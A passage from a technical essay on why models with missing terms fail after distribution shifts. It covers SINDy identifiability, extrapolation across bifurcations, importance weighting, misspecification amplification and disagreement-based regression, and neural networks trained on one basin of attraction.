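On the narrow range, fitting a quadratic gives far worse results than fitting a straight line, even though only the quadratic class contains the truth. The estimate of c is typically off by about 13, and x² multiplies that error by as much as 9 in the new regime. The straight line only leaves out a term whose coefficient is 1. In this example, adding the squared term lowers the expected post-shift error only if c is larger than the standard error of its estimate. For c = 1, that requires more than 180 observations on [0, 1] and more than 1.8 million on [0, 0.1].

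Held-out data from the old regime hardly help in choosing between the straight line and the curve. On the narrow range, the expected held-out error is 1.0002 for the line and 1.0003 for the curve, which slightly favours the model without the term. A Bayesian analyst whose prior for c has a standard deviation of 3 avoids the wild estimates but learns little about c. If the prior leaves a and b unconstrained, 10,000 observations from the narrow range reduce that standard deviation only to 2.9, whereas the same number from [0, 1] reduce it to 0.13.

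Even the 180 million observations help only if the faint term keeps the same form outside the old range. For example, the function 2(1 − cos x) differs from x² by less than 0.00001 on [0, 0.1]. Telling the two apart there would take more than 100 billion observations, even if every coefficient were known. But at x = 3, x² is 9 and the other function is about 4. An analyst can estimate the curvature near zero from the data, but has to supply the formula used to extrapolate to x = 3.

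The measurements must also be free of small systematic errors. With c = 1, the part of x² that a straight line cannot fit is at most 0.002 on the narrow range. A gauge whose response bends by that much would produce the same curvature, and averaging more readings from it would not remove the error.

### A library that contains the right terms

An analyst who has the right formula can sometimes learn about a whole system from a small part of it. *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Göring, Hess and colleagues, 2024) proves such a result for systems that evolve in time. The state of such a system is a list of numbers x, which changes at the rate ẋ = f(x). A trajectory is the path the state follows from a given starting point.

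Most trajectories eventually settle into a lasting pattern, such as a point of rest, a repeating cycle or bounded chaotic motion. The states in this pattern form an attractor, and the starting points that lead to it form its basin of attraction. A marble in a tray with two hollows has two attractors, and the ridge between the hollows separates their basins. If all the recordings come from one hollow, a push over the ridge takes the marble into a regime that the data do not cover.

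Göring and colleagues analyse SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics), which Brunton and colleagues introduced in 2016. SINDy estimates each variable's rate of change from successive measurements and builds a table with one row per moment and one column per candidate function, such as 1, x, x², x³ and cos x. The candidate functions form the library, which defines the hypothesis class. A sparse regression then fits the rates of change using as few columns as possible. One common version fits all the columns by least squares, sets the small coefficients to zero and refits the rest.

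The theorem assumes that the library contains every term of the true equation and that the columns are independent along at least one trajectory in the data, meaning that no weighted sum of them is zero at every moment unless all the weights are zero. Then only the true equation fits the data exactly, so one such trajectory from one basin determines how the system behaves in every other basin.

#### The exception

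The theorem does not apply when every trajectory in the data satisfies an equation in the library functions. On the circle x² + y² = 1, for example, the columns for x², y² and 1 are linearly dependent, so adding any multiple of x² + y² − 1 to the fitted equation does not change the fit. The same problem arose earlier with the columns x and |x − 1|, which add up to 1 at every old input.

Göring and colleagues demonstrate this with a system that has two cycles. They gave SINDy all polynomials up to degree 6, which include the right terms. SINDy recovered the whole system from a trajectory containing the inner cycle, which satisfies no such equation. It returned a wrong system from data on the outer cycle, which is the circle above. The true equations have degree 5, but on the circle they reduce to ẋ = 2y and ẏ = −2x, which describe steady rotation. These equations fit every observation on the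 circle, so a preference for few terms favours them.

Before trusting a fit, an analyst can check for this problem by multiplying each pair of columns, summing the products over all the data and arranging the sums in a matrix. If the matrix is singular, the trajectory satisfies an equation in the library functions. When the noise in the rates of change has variance 1, this matrix is the Fisher information matrix of the sample, so this is the same check that failed for the curved term in the running example.

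In some systems, no trajectory passes the uniqueness check. For example, a frictionless oscillator conserves energy, so each orbit satisfies its own equation. Göring and colleagues prove that removing functions from the library can make the solution unique. But that solution is correct only if the true equation contains none of the removed functions, and the data fit equally well whichever of the functions related by the orbit's equation the analyst removes.

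The curved term in the running example also falls under the exception, because it is zero along any trajectory that never goes above x = 1. Polynomials in one variable avoid the exception because a polynomial that is zero on an interval is zero everywhere. The theorem therefore covers terms that are always active, even in a basin no one has observed, but not a term that is zero throughout the data.

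#### Removing one term from the library

Göring and colleagues also test what happens when the library is incomplete. They use the Duffing oscillator, whose position x and velocity v obey

ẋ = v and v̇ = −v/2 + x − x³/10.

The oscillator can rest at x = 0 and x = ±3.16, where x − x³/10 = 0, and the two outer points are attractors. When its library included polynomials up to third order, SINDy recovered both basins of attraction from data in only one of them. Without the third-order term, the equation it recovered was at best locally correct.

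No amount of data from the first basin could help, because no equation in the reduced class has both attractors, whatever its coefficients. Without x³, the force on an oscillator at rest is at most a quadratic function of x. A quadratic has at most two zeros, and the force can push back towards only one of them, so the model can have at most one stable rest point.

The missing term is nevertheless hard to detect near the attractor that the data cover. If u is the distance from the rest point at 3.16, the force is −2u − 0.95u² − 0.1u³. Within 0.3 of the rest point, the last term is at most 0.003, while the first reaches 0.6. A library that stops at second order can therefore fit the later part of each recording very well. Göring and colleagues point out that a library that fails on the training data is probably missing important terms, but a library that fits the training data may be missing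 them too.

#### Why a larger library is not a safe remedy

Göring and colleagues warn that a library that is too large leaves the problem underdetermined, which is a risk of including every function that might matter. Each additional column makes it more likely that some weighted sum of columns is zero throughout the data, and this is certain once there are more columns than rows.

The number of observations needed rises well before that point. With old inputs uniform on [0, 1], the variance of the estimated coefficient of x² is 180/n if the class stops at x². Adding a column for x³ raises it to 6,480/n, and also adding x⁴ raises it to 79,380/n, even if neither extra term is in the true relation. A standard error of 0.1 then takes about 7.9 million observations instead of 18,000. Sparse regression can recover much of the lost precision when it is clear from the data which columns are unnecessary.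 Otherwise, it tends to drop terms that add little to the fit on the old data, and the term that matters after the change may be one of them.

The theorem concerns exact fits to noiseless data, so it shows only whether the coefficients are identified. In noisy data, nearly dependent columns make the estimates very uncertain, as happened with the faint squared term. For a cubic term in a single variable, the variance of the estimated coefficient is 2,800/(n·L⁶), so halving the observed range multiplies the number of observations needed for the same precision by 64. A recording made after the oscillator has nearly settled covers a narrow range, so it provides little information about the x³ term.

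The most important assumption is that the library contains the right terms. Standard tests of these methods often meet it by design, because many benchmark systems consist of polynomials and a polynomial library contains their terms. Göring and colleagues surveyed 59 papers and counted only six uses of experimental data and three of systems with several attractors. They expect the assumption to fail for complex systems such as the climate or the brain, and they note that SINDy fails on many empirical datasets. They also prove that the guarantee does not hold for a class flexible enough to approximate any smooth system.

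### A control parameter that varied before the change

In the Duffing example, the equation stays fixed and the state moves into a new basin. A system can also change its behaviour because an outside condition changes, such as the inflow of a chemical or the strength of heating. The number describing this condition is called a control parameter. At certain values, an attractor can disappear, lose its stability or change from a point of rest into a cycle. Mathematicians call this a bifurcation, and it is one kind of tipping point.

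A system can reach a tipping point without a new term entering its equation. Suppose one part of the system's rate of change is p·x, where p is the control parameter. If p has always been 20, then p·x is always 20 times x, and an analyst cannot tell from the data how much of the effect of x depends on p. Data in which p varied let the analyst separate the part that depends on p from the part that doesn't, and then predict what happens at p = 30, provided that the same relation still holds there.

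Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, apply this idea to neural networks. They train one model on a family of systems that differ only in the control parameter. The weights for each system are θ_c + l·θ_v, where the whole family shares θ_c and θ_v, and the model learns a separate number l, called a feature, for each system. Earlier work had found that the learned features often track the true control parameter, but such models still usually needed new data and further training to handle a new regime. Trede and colleagues attribute this to three mismatches between the models and physical systems.

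#### Too many effects of one parameter

The first mismatch concerns the Jacobian, a matrix that describes how a small change in each variable affects the rate of change of every variable. Its eigenvalues determine whether small disturbances grow or die out. In many physical systems, the control parameter affects very few entries of this matrix. In Edward Lorenz's 1963 model of convection, the parameter ρ, which represents the strength of heating, affects only one. In a standard model like those described above, the feature can affect every entry. Small false effects may do no harm in the training range, but outside it they grow in proportion to the feature and can create tipping points that the real system does not have.

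The remedy is to penalise the size of the weights in θ_v, which pushes most of them to zero, and to restrict θ_v to a low-rank matrix. Both steps limit how many separate ways the feature can alter the model.

The supporting proof assumes that training leaves the false effects unconstrained, but data that cover every direction of the state space would constrain an absent effect to zero. The assumption is more plausible when trajectories settle quickly, or when the model has more internal variables than the system. The continuous-time Lorenz model in the experiments had 12 internal variables for a system with three. The proof also gives only an upper limit on how far the eigenvalues can move. It therefore shows that false tipping points are possible, and the experiments are needed to determine whether they occur.

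#### Position and stability tied together

The second mismatch occurs because a single feature controls both where the rest points lie and how stable they are. In real systems, these properties can change at different rates as the control parameter grows. Trede and colleagues prove that if such a model matches the growth of the Jacobian, its rest points can move only slowly or not at all at large parameter values. With ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, the rest points' distance from the origin stays bounded. With bounded activation functions, that distance grows at most logarithmically.

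The remedy, called feature splitting, gives each system two features. One adjusts only the weights that enter the Jacobian, and the other adjusts only the terms that shift the rates of change by a constant. In the experiments, two features that could each adjust every weight did not have the same effect, because nothing assigned them to separate tasks.

#### The error from discrete time steps

The third mismatch affects models that predict the state one time step ahead. If ẋ = px, the state grows by a factor of e^(pΔt) over a step of length Δt. A model whose weights are linear in its feature can match 1 + pΔt but misses the next term, ½(pΔt)². Neither of the other remedies removes this error, but Trede and colleagues derive a range of features within which it stays below a chosen tolerance ε:

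‖½(Ĵ₀ − I + l·Ĵ₁)²‖ ≤ ε,

where Ĵ₀ + l·Ĵ₁ is the Jacobian of the fitted model and I is the identity matrix. For the equation ẋ = px, this condition becomes |pΔt| ≤ √(2ε). With a tolerance of 0.005, p can go up to 10 if the time step is 0.01, but only up to 1 if the time step is 0.1.

The range limits only this one source of error and assumes that the model has learned the linear part correctly, so a forecast inside it can still fail. The two test systems are also a weak test of the range. The troublesome term contains the square of the matrix that multiplies p. The control parameter does not appear in the Jacobian of one system, and in the Lorenz model it appears in a single off-diagonal entry, so this square is zero in both.

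#### Predictions across tipping points

The experiments were zero-shot, meaning that the models received no data from the new regime. The first system was the Selkov model of oscillations in the breakdown of sugar, with equations

ẋ = −x + 0.1y + x²y and ẏ = b − 0.1y − x²y.

Here the control parameter is the inflow b. Trede and colleagues trained models on 15 values of b between 0.8 and 1.1, all of which lead to a state of rest, and tested them on 15 values between 0.3 and 0.8. Models with feature splitting were much more accurate outside the training range than models without it, and predicted that oscillations would begin as b fell and that the system would return to rest at still lower values.

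Stability analysis of the Selkov equations shows that the rest point is unstable for b between about 0.42 and 0.79, so the first tipping point lies only about 0.01 beyond the training range of 0.8 to 1.1. The training data could reveal this tipping point, because the rate at which small disturbances die out falls from 0.23 per unit of time at b = 1.1 to 0.005 at b = 0.8, and a model that has learned this trend needs to extend it only slightly. The second tipping point is a harder test because it lies 0.38 beyond the training range, which is only 0.3 wide.

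The Lorenz model has the equations

ẋ = 10(y − x), ẏ = x(ρ − z) − y and ż = xy − (8/3)z.

Trede and colleagues trained models on 16 values of ρ between 5 and 22.5, where trajectories settle at one of two rest points, and tested them on 30 values between 22.5 and 35. A chaotic attractor appears at about 24.06, and the rest points become unstable at about 24.74. At ρ = 29, a discrete-time model with the sparse, low-rank restriction reproduced the chaotic motion, while the same model without the restriction settled at a rest point. Continuous-time models showed a similar contrast.

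Feature splitting accounted for most of the improvement in the Selkov model, and adding the sparse, low-rank restriction did not consistently help further. In the Lorenz model, predictions still diverged with feature splitting alone, and using both remedies gave the lowest error. These comparisons use the median of ten trained models per setting. An analyst with data only from the old regime would not know which problem to expect, so using both remedies seems sensible, although two small simulated systems are limited evidence.

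The Lorenz training data may also have contained temporary versions of the chaotic motion that becomes permanent after the change. For ρ between about 13.9 and 24.06, a trajectory can wander chaotically for some time before it settles at one of the two rest points. Several of the training values of ρ lie in this range, and the training trajectories started from random points.

#### What the extrapolation assumes

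To make a prediction, Trede and colleagues fit a curve to the learned features as a function of the known control parameter values, then extend it to get a feature for the new value. They choose between two kinds of power law and a parabola by cross-validation, holding out a fifth of the training systems at a time. This step uses the control parameter's values both before and after the change, so the paper's description of the approach as not requiring explicit knowledge of the true control parameters may be true of training but isn't true here. The held-out systems also come from the training range, so the chosen curve may still bend the wrong way outside it.

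Other methods also extrapolate across tipping points. *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* lists several that give the model the control parameter as an input.

Kim and colleagues showed in 2021 that reservoir computing can do this. A reservoir computer is a recurrent network with fixed random connections, in which training adjusts only the final linear layer, called the readout. In *Extrapolating learned dynamics across bifurcations based on generalized synchronization*, Chen and Inubushi (2026) write that the mechanism is not yet understood. They propose a formula that combines readouts trained at two parameter values. In their Lorenz example, they train readouts at ρ = 23 and ρ = 24, both below the onset of chaos, and the formula extrapolates the change between them to about ρ = 25.

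Such extrapolation does not always work. *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* (2026) also cites experiments by Zhai and colleagues in which models failed to predict collapses that were absent from their training data, despite reservoir computing's earlier successes.

All these methods require that the control parameter varied in the training data and that its effect follows the same rule on both sides of the tipping point. In the Lorenz and Selkov models, every term is already active in the training data, and only the value of one coefficient or constant changes. If the Lorenz equations also contained a term proportional to max(0, ρ − 23), that term would be zero at all 16 training values of ρ, so the training data could not determine even its sign.

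## How large can the error become when the two regimes overlap?

The spring engineer may occasionally have hung a heavy weight without meaning to study yielding. Suppose 1% of the old loads were heavy, so that old inputs are uniform on [1, 3] with probability 0.01 and uniform on [0, 1] otherwise. New inputs are still uniform on [1, 3]. Loads in that range are 100 times as common as before, so the density ratio there is 100, whereas it was infinite without any overlap.

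The old data now contain information about the curved term. If the hypothesis class includes c·max(0, x−1)², unlimited old data determine c, and 10,000 old observations leave an expected post-shift error of about 0.01. If the class contains only straight lines, least squares on unlimited old data gives roughly 2.73x − 0.34, which has a post-shift error of 18.3. That is lower than the 28.8 from old data without heavy loads, but much higher than the 0.8 from the best line for the new regime, 8x − 8.

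In a well-specified class, the true function has the smallest possible error at every input, so it is the best choice however often each input occurs. In the example, no straight line is best at every load. Improving the fit at heavy loads worsens it at light loads, and least squares weights each load by how often it occurs in the data. Light loads make up 99% of the observations, so they largely determine the line.

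### Giving rare observations more weight

Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, proposed changing the tradeoff by weighting each observation in the fit. The best-known choice of weight is the density ratio r(x), and the method is now called importance weighting. It works because multiplying the old density of inputs by r(x) gives the new density, and therefore

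average loss on new data = average of r(x)·loss on old data,

provided that the change is a covariate shift. In the spring example, light loads get a weight of 0 and heavy loads a weight of 100. With unlimited old data, the weighted fit converges on 8x − 8.

Weighting increases the variance of the fit because the fit then depends mostly on a small part of the sample. A common measure of the loss of precision is the effective sample size, which is n divided by the mean of the squared weights when the weights average 1. The table compares several fits to the old data, including a compromise that raises the heavy loads' share of the total weight to half.

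| Fit to old data | Post-shift error with unlimited data | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Line, equal weights | 18.3 | n |
| Line, half the weight on heavy loads | 3.5 | n/25 |
| Line, density-ratio weights | 0.8 | n/100 |
| Line plus curved term, equal weights | 0 | n |

With 10,000 old observations, density-ratio weights help on balance. About 100 observations get nonzero weight, and the expected error is about 0.84. But if the true relation were y = 2x throughout, the same weights would only raise the estimation error after the change, from about 24/n to about 200/n, because the weighted fit discards every observation with a light load.

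Shimodaira shows that, asymptotically, the density ratio is the best weight for a misspecified model and equal weights are best for a correct one. For moderate samples, the best choice lies between the two, and Shimodaira selects it with an information criterion that estimates the expected loss.

Later simulations gave similar results. Zhang and colleagues weight observations by the density ratio raised to powers from 0 (ordinary least squares) to 1 (full weighting), and average the resulting models. Full weighting did badly under their stronger shift because of its high variance. Ordinary least squares remained competitive when the sample was small and the noise high, while stronger correction helped more as the noise fell. (Such powers would not soften the weights in the spring example, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero.) *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence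 of sub-population shifts* (2024) instead varies each group's share of the total weight, as in the compromise above. In its simulations, variance makes up more of the expected loss when there are fewer observations or more input variables, which favours shares closer to those in the training data.

Estimating any of these weights requires enough new inputs to compare their density with that of the old inputs. Kato and colleagues point out that estimating the two densities separately and dividing them magnifies the errors in both. Better estimators of the ratio still usually converge more slowly than the coefficients of a simple regression would, and their error biases those coefficients. Kato and colleagues reduce this bias by adding a flexible estimate of the outcome. Their method converges on the right fit if either the ratio estimate or the outcome estimate converges on the true values.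 Both the ratio and the outcome are hardest to estimate where old observations are scarce, which is where a missing component is likely to matter.

The density ratio can also grow without limit even when the regimes overlap. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, give the example of old inputs that are uniform on [0, 1] and new inputs with density −log x, whose ratio goes to infinity near zero. Their method estimates the density ratio of the new inputs to a mixture of old and new inputs, which is bounded, then truncates the estimate and converts it back to the original ratio. For an equal mixture, the bounded ratio is at most 2, and a true density ratio of 100 corresponds to 1.98. An estimate that is too low by 0.01 converts back to about 66, so large ratios remain difficult to estimate. Liu and colleagues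 prove near-optimal convergence rates under smoothness conditions if the number of inputs without outcomes grows as a power of the number of labelled observations. *Spectral Algorithms in Misspecified Regression* (2025) also truncates the weights and bounds the resulting error. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) cites evidence that ratio correction can be fragile even when a shift looks minor, and recommends studying when analysts can do without it.

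### Misspecification amplification

An analyst who must choose a model before the regime changes has no inputs from the new regime, so they cannot compute the weights. Amortila and colleagues study how badly least squares can do in this case. They assume that the true function f* does not change, that no input becomes more than C times as frequent, and that the class contains a function f̄ within ε of f* at every input. The new distribution is otherwise unrestricted.

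The last assumption is stronger than assuming a small average error, because it bounds the error of f̄ by ε at every input. The squared error of f̄ is therefore at most ε² in any new regime. So the class contains a function that stays accurate when the regime changes, but least squares may not select it.

With unlimited old data, the new error is at most C·ε². Least squares picks the function with the lowest old error, which cannot exceed the old error of f̄ and is therefore at most ε². The new error averages the same squared errors with weights of at most C, so it is at most C times the old error. With finite data, Amortila and colleagues prove a bound of the same order plus a statistical term proportional to C·log|F|/n, where |F| is the number of functions in the class.

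The straight-line example illustrates the second step. The line 2.73x − 0.34 has an error of 0.23 in the old regime, so its error in the new regime can be at most 23. Its actual error there is 18.3.

#### A class of two functions

Amortila and colleagues use a class of two functions to show that the error of least squares can come arbitrarily close to C·ε². For example, when ε = 0.05 and C = 100, old inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and new inputs are uniform on [0, 0.01]. The outcome is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the true function is 0.5 everywhere. The safe function f̄ predicts 0.55 everywhere. The other function, f_bad, correctly predicts 0.5 for the 99% of old inputs above 0.01, but predicts almost 1 for inputs between 0 and 0.01.

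| Function | Error on most old inputs | Error between 0 and 0.01 | Old squared error | New squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f̄ | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| f_bad | 0 | just under 0.5 | just under 0.0025 | just under 0.25 |

With unlimited data, least squares selects f_bad because its old error is slightly lower. f_bad is off by nearly 0.5 on 1% of the old inputs, which adds at most 0.5² × 0.01 = 0.0025 to the mean squared error before the shift but accounts for all of it afterwards. Amortila and colleagues call this misspecification amplification, because the density ratio multiplies the error due to misspecification even though the class contains a function that avoids the amplification.

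More old data can even increase the expected error after the shift. Suppose f_bad errs by 0.49 in the rare region, so that its old error is 0.002401. The two functions then have such similar errors on old data that, with a modest sample, the choice between them is almost random. With 10,000 observations, least squares picks f_bad about 56% of the time, and the expected post-shift error is 0.13. With a million observations, it picks f_bad about 92% of the time, and the expected error rises to 0.22. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025), which builds on the work of Amortila and colleagues, addresses more generally how estimation error can add to the error from misspecification or offset it. The paper proposes choosing training inputs so that estimation error offsets misspecification error where misspecification is worst.

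#### How typical is the construction?

Not every class contains a function like f_bad, which concentrates all its error in the region that the new regime will occupy. According to *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (2026), Maran and Szepesvári showed in 2025 that the amplification in least squares depends on the class's Lebesgue constant, the largest factor by which fitting the class to a function can increase that function's greatest absolute value. If the constant is Λ, least squares with unlimited data errs by at most (1 + Λ)ε at any input.

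When the model is a straight line and the old inputs are spread evenly over an interval, Λ is 5/3. The fitted line is then off by at most 2.7ε anywhere in that interval, and its squared error there is at most 7.1ε², even if C is a million, because a straight line cannot be nearly perfect on 99% of an interval and far off on the rest. *Sharper Guarantees* proves that amplification is only logarithmic for some smooth classes defined by kernels, which are functions that measure the similarity of two inputs. Whether the error can reach the worst case of C·ε² therefore depends on the class, and Amortila and colleagues leave open how common the problem is in practice.

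### Disagreement-based regression

Two obvious repairs do not solve the problem. One established method finds the best-fitting function in the class, then looks for the best mixture of it with another function in the class. In the construction, this method settles on an equal mixture of f̄ and f_bad, which has a post-shift error of about 0.076. This error is less than a third of 0.25 but still grows in proportion to C. Minimising the largest deviation from an observed outcome fails because of noise. Amortila and colleagues give the example of outcomes that equal 1 a quarter of the time. Once a 1 appears in the sample, a prediction of 0.5 has a smaller largest deviation than the correct prediction of 0.25.

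Their own method, disagreement-based regression, starts from the reason that f_bad wins. It beats f̄ by a small margin on 99% of the inputs, and these small gains outweigh a large loss on the remaining 1%. The method therefore compares two functions only where their predictions differ by at least a threshold τ. It picks the function f that minimises

max over g of the average of 1{|f(x) − g(x)| ≥ τ}·[(f(x) − y)² − (g(x) − y)²],

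where the indicator 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For every candidate f, the formula finds the rival g that beats it by the most where the two clearly disagree. The chosen function is the one whose worst defeat is smallest. (This use of disagreement is separate from attempts to estimate a model's accuracy after a shift.)

Let ε = 0.05 and τ = 3ε = 0.15. For inputs above 0.01, the two functions differ by only 0.05, which is less than τ, so the comparison excludes those inputs. Between 0 and 0.01, the functions differ by nearly 0.45, and f̄ is much closer to the outcomes on average. The method therefore picks f̄, and the post-shift error is 0.0025.

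The same reasoning works for larger classes. Wherever f and f̄ differ by at least 3ε, f is at least 2ε from the truth while f̄ is within ε of it, so no rival can beat f̄ there except by chance. Wherever they differ by less than 3ε, f is within 4ε of the truth, which limits the damage. Amortila and colleagues prove that with high probability

post-shift error ≤ 17ε² + a constant × C·log|F|/n.

The density ratio now multiplies only the part that shrinks with more data. In the example, 17ε² is 0.0425, compared with nearly 0.25 for least squares.

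This guarantee improves on C·ε² only if C is greater than 17. Amortila and colleagues can lower the 17 to 10, but the statistical term then shrinks as 1/√n instead of 1/n, and they don't know the best possible constant. The proof covers only finite classes and bounded outcomes, although they expect that they can relax both restrictions. The threshold depends on ε, which an analyst rarely knows, but an extension of the method chooses the threshold from the data. A more serious obstacle is that the search over pairs of functions does not appear to be computationally tractable. The paper proves that amplification is avoidable in theory but reports no experiments.

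The paper's main application is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to choose actions that earn rewards. The program's choices shift its own inputs, because a new way of acting leads to situations that were rare in the training record. When the program learns from a fixed record, the performance loss due to misspecification is proportional to ε√C for a standard algorithm, but only to ε if disagreement-based regression replaces least squares. This requires the record to cover every situation that the candidate strategies might reach, at frequencies within a factor of C of those the strategies would produce. Earlier lower bounds show that the factor √C is unavoidable under a weaker condition, which limits only how much prediction errors can grow from the record to the new situations.

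### When the missing component is large

The guarantee of order ε² is useful only if ε is small, and a missing component can make ε large. By definition, ε covers every input, including those that were rare before the change. If no function in the class can approximate the new component, even the function with the smallest maximum error has a large error on some input.

In the spring example, the line with the smallest maximum error between 0 and 3 is 6x − 2.67. It misses the truth by 2.67 at both ends and once in between, so ε is 2.67. Leaving aside the requirement of bounded outcomes, 17ε² is about 121. This is more than six times the error of the plain least-squares line, so the guarantee is no use to the engineer. Importance weighting can do much better here because it uses the new inputs to choose a line for heavy loads alone. But no straight line can get below the approximation error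 of 0.8. With the oscillating component, nearly all of the error is approximation error, so the weights would make almost no difference.

The average error on old data can be small even when ε is large. Amortila and colleagues remark that amplification is unavoidable within the class if misspecification is measured by that average instead. Suppose the class contains only f_bad. Its average squared error on old data is 0.0025, the same as that of a function that errs by 0.05 everywhere, but it rises to 0.25 after the shift. Reweighting the data or comparing candidates cannot help, because the class contains no better function. An engineer who sees only an overall old error of 0.0025 therefore cannot tell whether ε is 0.05 or 0.5. The engineer can find out only by examining the heavy-load observations separately, with enough of them to distinguish a systematic error from noise.

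### The joint-error term λ

Classification theory has a term for the case in which no function in the class does well in both regimes. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, define λ as the smallest sum of old and new error that any single function in the class achieves. Apart from sampling error, their bound for any function h in the class is

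new error of h ≤ old error of h + d/2 + λ.

Here d/2 is Poudel's D, the largest difference between the regimes in how often two functions in the class disagree. The proof uses the function h* that attains λ. The new error of h is at most the new error of h* plus the share of new inputs on which h and h* disagree. That share is at most d/2 larger than the share of old inputs on which they disagree, and the share for old inputs is at most the sum of their old errors.

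An analyst can estimate the old error from old data and d from inputs without outcomes, but estimating λ also requires new outcomes. The paper focuses on small λ as the case most relevant to adaptation, and warns that when λ is large, training on old data alone cannot be expected to produce a good classifier for the new regime. A term missing from the hypothesis class can make λ large.

For instance, let the true label be 0 on 99% of the old inputs and 1 in a rare region, and let all new inputs fall in that region. The class contains only two functions, "always 0" and "always 1". They disagree at every input in both regimes, so d is 0 even though the inputs have changed. The function "always 0" has an old error of 0.01 and a new error of 1. Since "always 1" has an old error of 0.99 and a new error of 0, λ is 0.99. The bound for "always 0" is therefore 0.01 + 0 + 0.99 = 1, which equals its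 actual new error, but the whole increase over the old error comes from λ, which the analyst cannot observe.

The size of λ also does not show what kind of remedy would work. In this case a few new outcomes are enough, because "always 1" is perfect in the new regime and the error of "always 0" is all selection gap. Suppose that half the labels in the rare region were 1 and half were 0, in a fine pattern that neither function can represent. λ would fall to 0.505, but the error would be harder to repair. New outcomes would no longer help, because both functions would be wrong half the time and all of the error would be approximation error.

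λ still matters when the model is fitted to old and new outcomes together. If the fit gives weight α to the new error and 1 − α to the old, Ben-David and colleagues show that this weighted error differs from the new error by at most (1 − α)(d/2 + λ). λ drops out of this bound only when α = 1, which means the fit ignores the old data.

Enlarging the class lowers λ but can raise d. In the first case, where every label in the rare region is 1, adding the function that predicts 1 there and 0 elsewhere reduces λ to 0, because this function is perfect in both regimes. It disagrees with "always 0" on all new inputs but only 1% of old ones, which raises d/2 to 0.99. The bound for "always 0" is still 1, but the analyst can now see the danger from the inputs alone. Old data can also remove the danger, since a single old observation from the rare region rules out "always 0", and 500 old observations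 include at least one with a probability above 99%. If the region had never occurred before the change, λ would still be 0, but "always 0" would fit the old data perfectly, and the impossibility theorems would apply.

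## Does a large neural network escape the problem?

When a model limited to a straight line or a short list of terms fails, it is easy to blame the analyst, who could have chosen a better class. Neural networks seem to lack no term, because they are universal approximators. With enough hidden units, they can come as close as desired to any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs.

For the spring, this is correct as far as the hypothesis class is concerned. A network of ReLU units computes a function made of straight pieces. With about 20 hidden units, it can follow the curved term from x = 1 to x = 3 in pieces 0.1 wide, with an error of at most 0.008. Its approximation error is therefore practically zero in both regimes, and the curved term is, strictly speaking, no longer missing from the class.

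Training still has to find the right weights for those units. Each computes max(0, x − b) with b ≥ 1, so its output is zero at every old input. Gradient descent therefore leaves its outgoing weight at the initial value, as it did with c. If the trained network continues along 2x, its post-shift error is again 28.8, nearly all of which is selection gap. A larger network only adds more functions that agree on the old inputs and differ on the new ones.

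*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on generalisation beyond the training data, separates two conditions that people often confuse. The true relation is representable if the hypothesis class contains it, and observable if the training data determine which member of the class it is. In the paper's example, a ReLU network can exactly represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but a network trained on only three of the teeth does not produce the other forty-seven.

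### Many perfect fits to one basin

A single suitable trajectory can determine a whole dynamical system if the model uses the right library of terms. Göring and colleagues prove that this fails for the class of all systems whose rates of change vary smoothly with the state. If the true system has several attractors and the data cover only some of their basins, infinitely many systems in the class reproduce the observed basins without error, yet their error elsewhere exceeds some fixed positive amount. The theorem does not cover systems whose trajectories mix throughout the unobserved region.

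Adding a smooth bump to the rates of change in the true equations produces such systems, provided the bump lies inside the unobserved basin and is zero everywhere else. A trajectory that starts in the observed basin never leaves it, so the recordings from that basin are the same whatever the height of the bump.

The theorem shows that bad solutions exist, but not that training finds them. Göring and colleagues tested whether it does on the Duffing oscillator, using three common methods: a reservoir computer, a recurrent network built from ReLU units, and a neural ordinary differential equation, in which a network supplies the rates of change. They trained each method 50 times on four trajectories from one basin. The trained models matched those trajectories but failed to reproduce the other basin.

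One measure of failure compares where the true and modelled trajectories spend their time, averaged over starting points in both basins. Another counts the starting points from which the model's long-term behaviour is of the wrong kind or in the wrong place. Neither uses the usual squared error, which is uninformative for chaotic systems because even a perfect model soon drifts from the true path.

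Göring and colleagues then varied the amount of data for the recurrent network. With data from one basin, both error measures levelled off at high values no matter how many observations they added. With data from both basins, the errors fell quickly as the sample grew. All three methods learned the full system when the training data included both basins, so all three could represent it.

The Duffing models had fewer than 2,000 trainable weights. A second test, on a system with two chaotic attractors, used networks with up to about 30,600 weights and had the same outcome, but these are still tiny by current standards. The theorem does not depend on the size of the network, because it concerns what the data do not determine. The experiments are weaker evidence about which solution a very large network would learn among those that fit the data.

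The models lacked information about the system. The Duffing equations are symmetric, so reversing the signs of position and velocity turns any valid trajectory into another valid one. An analyst who knew this could mirror the recordings from one basin to obtain data for the other, but the recordings alone do not guarantee the symmetry.

### Why training can lose a correct solution

Göring and colleagues started with 20 recurrent networks that already reproduced both basins and retrained each of them 20 times on data from the first basin alone. The error in the first basin hardly changed, but the error in the second rose about 20-fold, even though no observation contradicted what the networks had learned about it.

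This differs from the spring example, where gradient descent would have left c at a correct starting value of 3. The reason is probably that c affects predictions only in the new regime, whereas most weights in a network affect them everywhere. A small adjustment that improves the fit in one basin can therefore change the predictions in the other, where no data are left to correct them.

Göring and colleagues give a more detailed account based on the shape of the loss, the training error as a function of all the weights. The solutions that covered both basins were saddle points rather than minima. At a saddle point, the loss rises in some directions and falls slightly in others, so training could still move away from these solutions. With data from both basins, the loss curved upwards in about 172 directions and was flat in about 182. Without the second basin, it curved upwards in only about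 103 and was flat in about 311, so fewer directions held the network in place.

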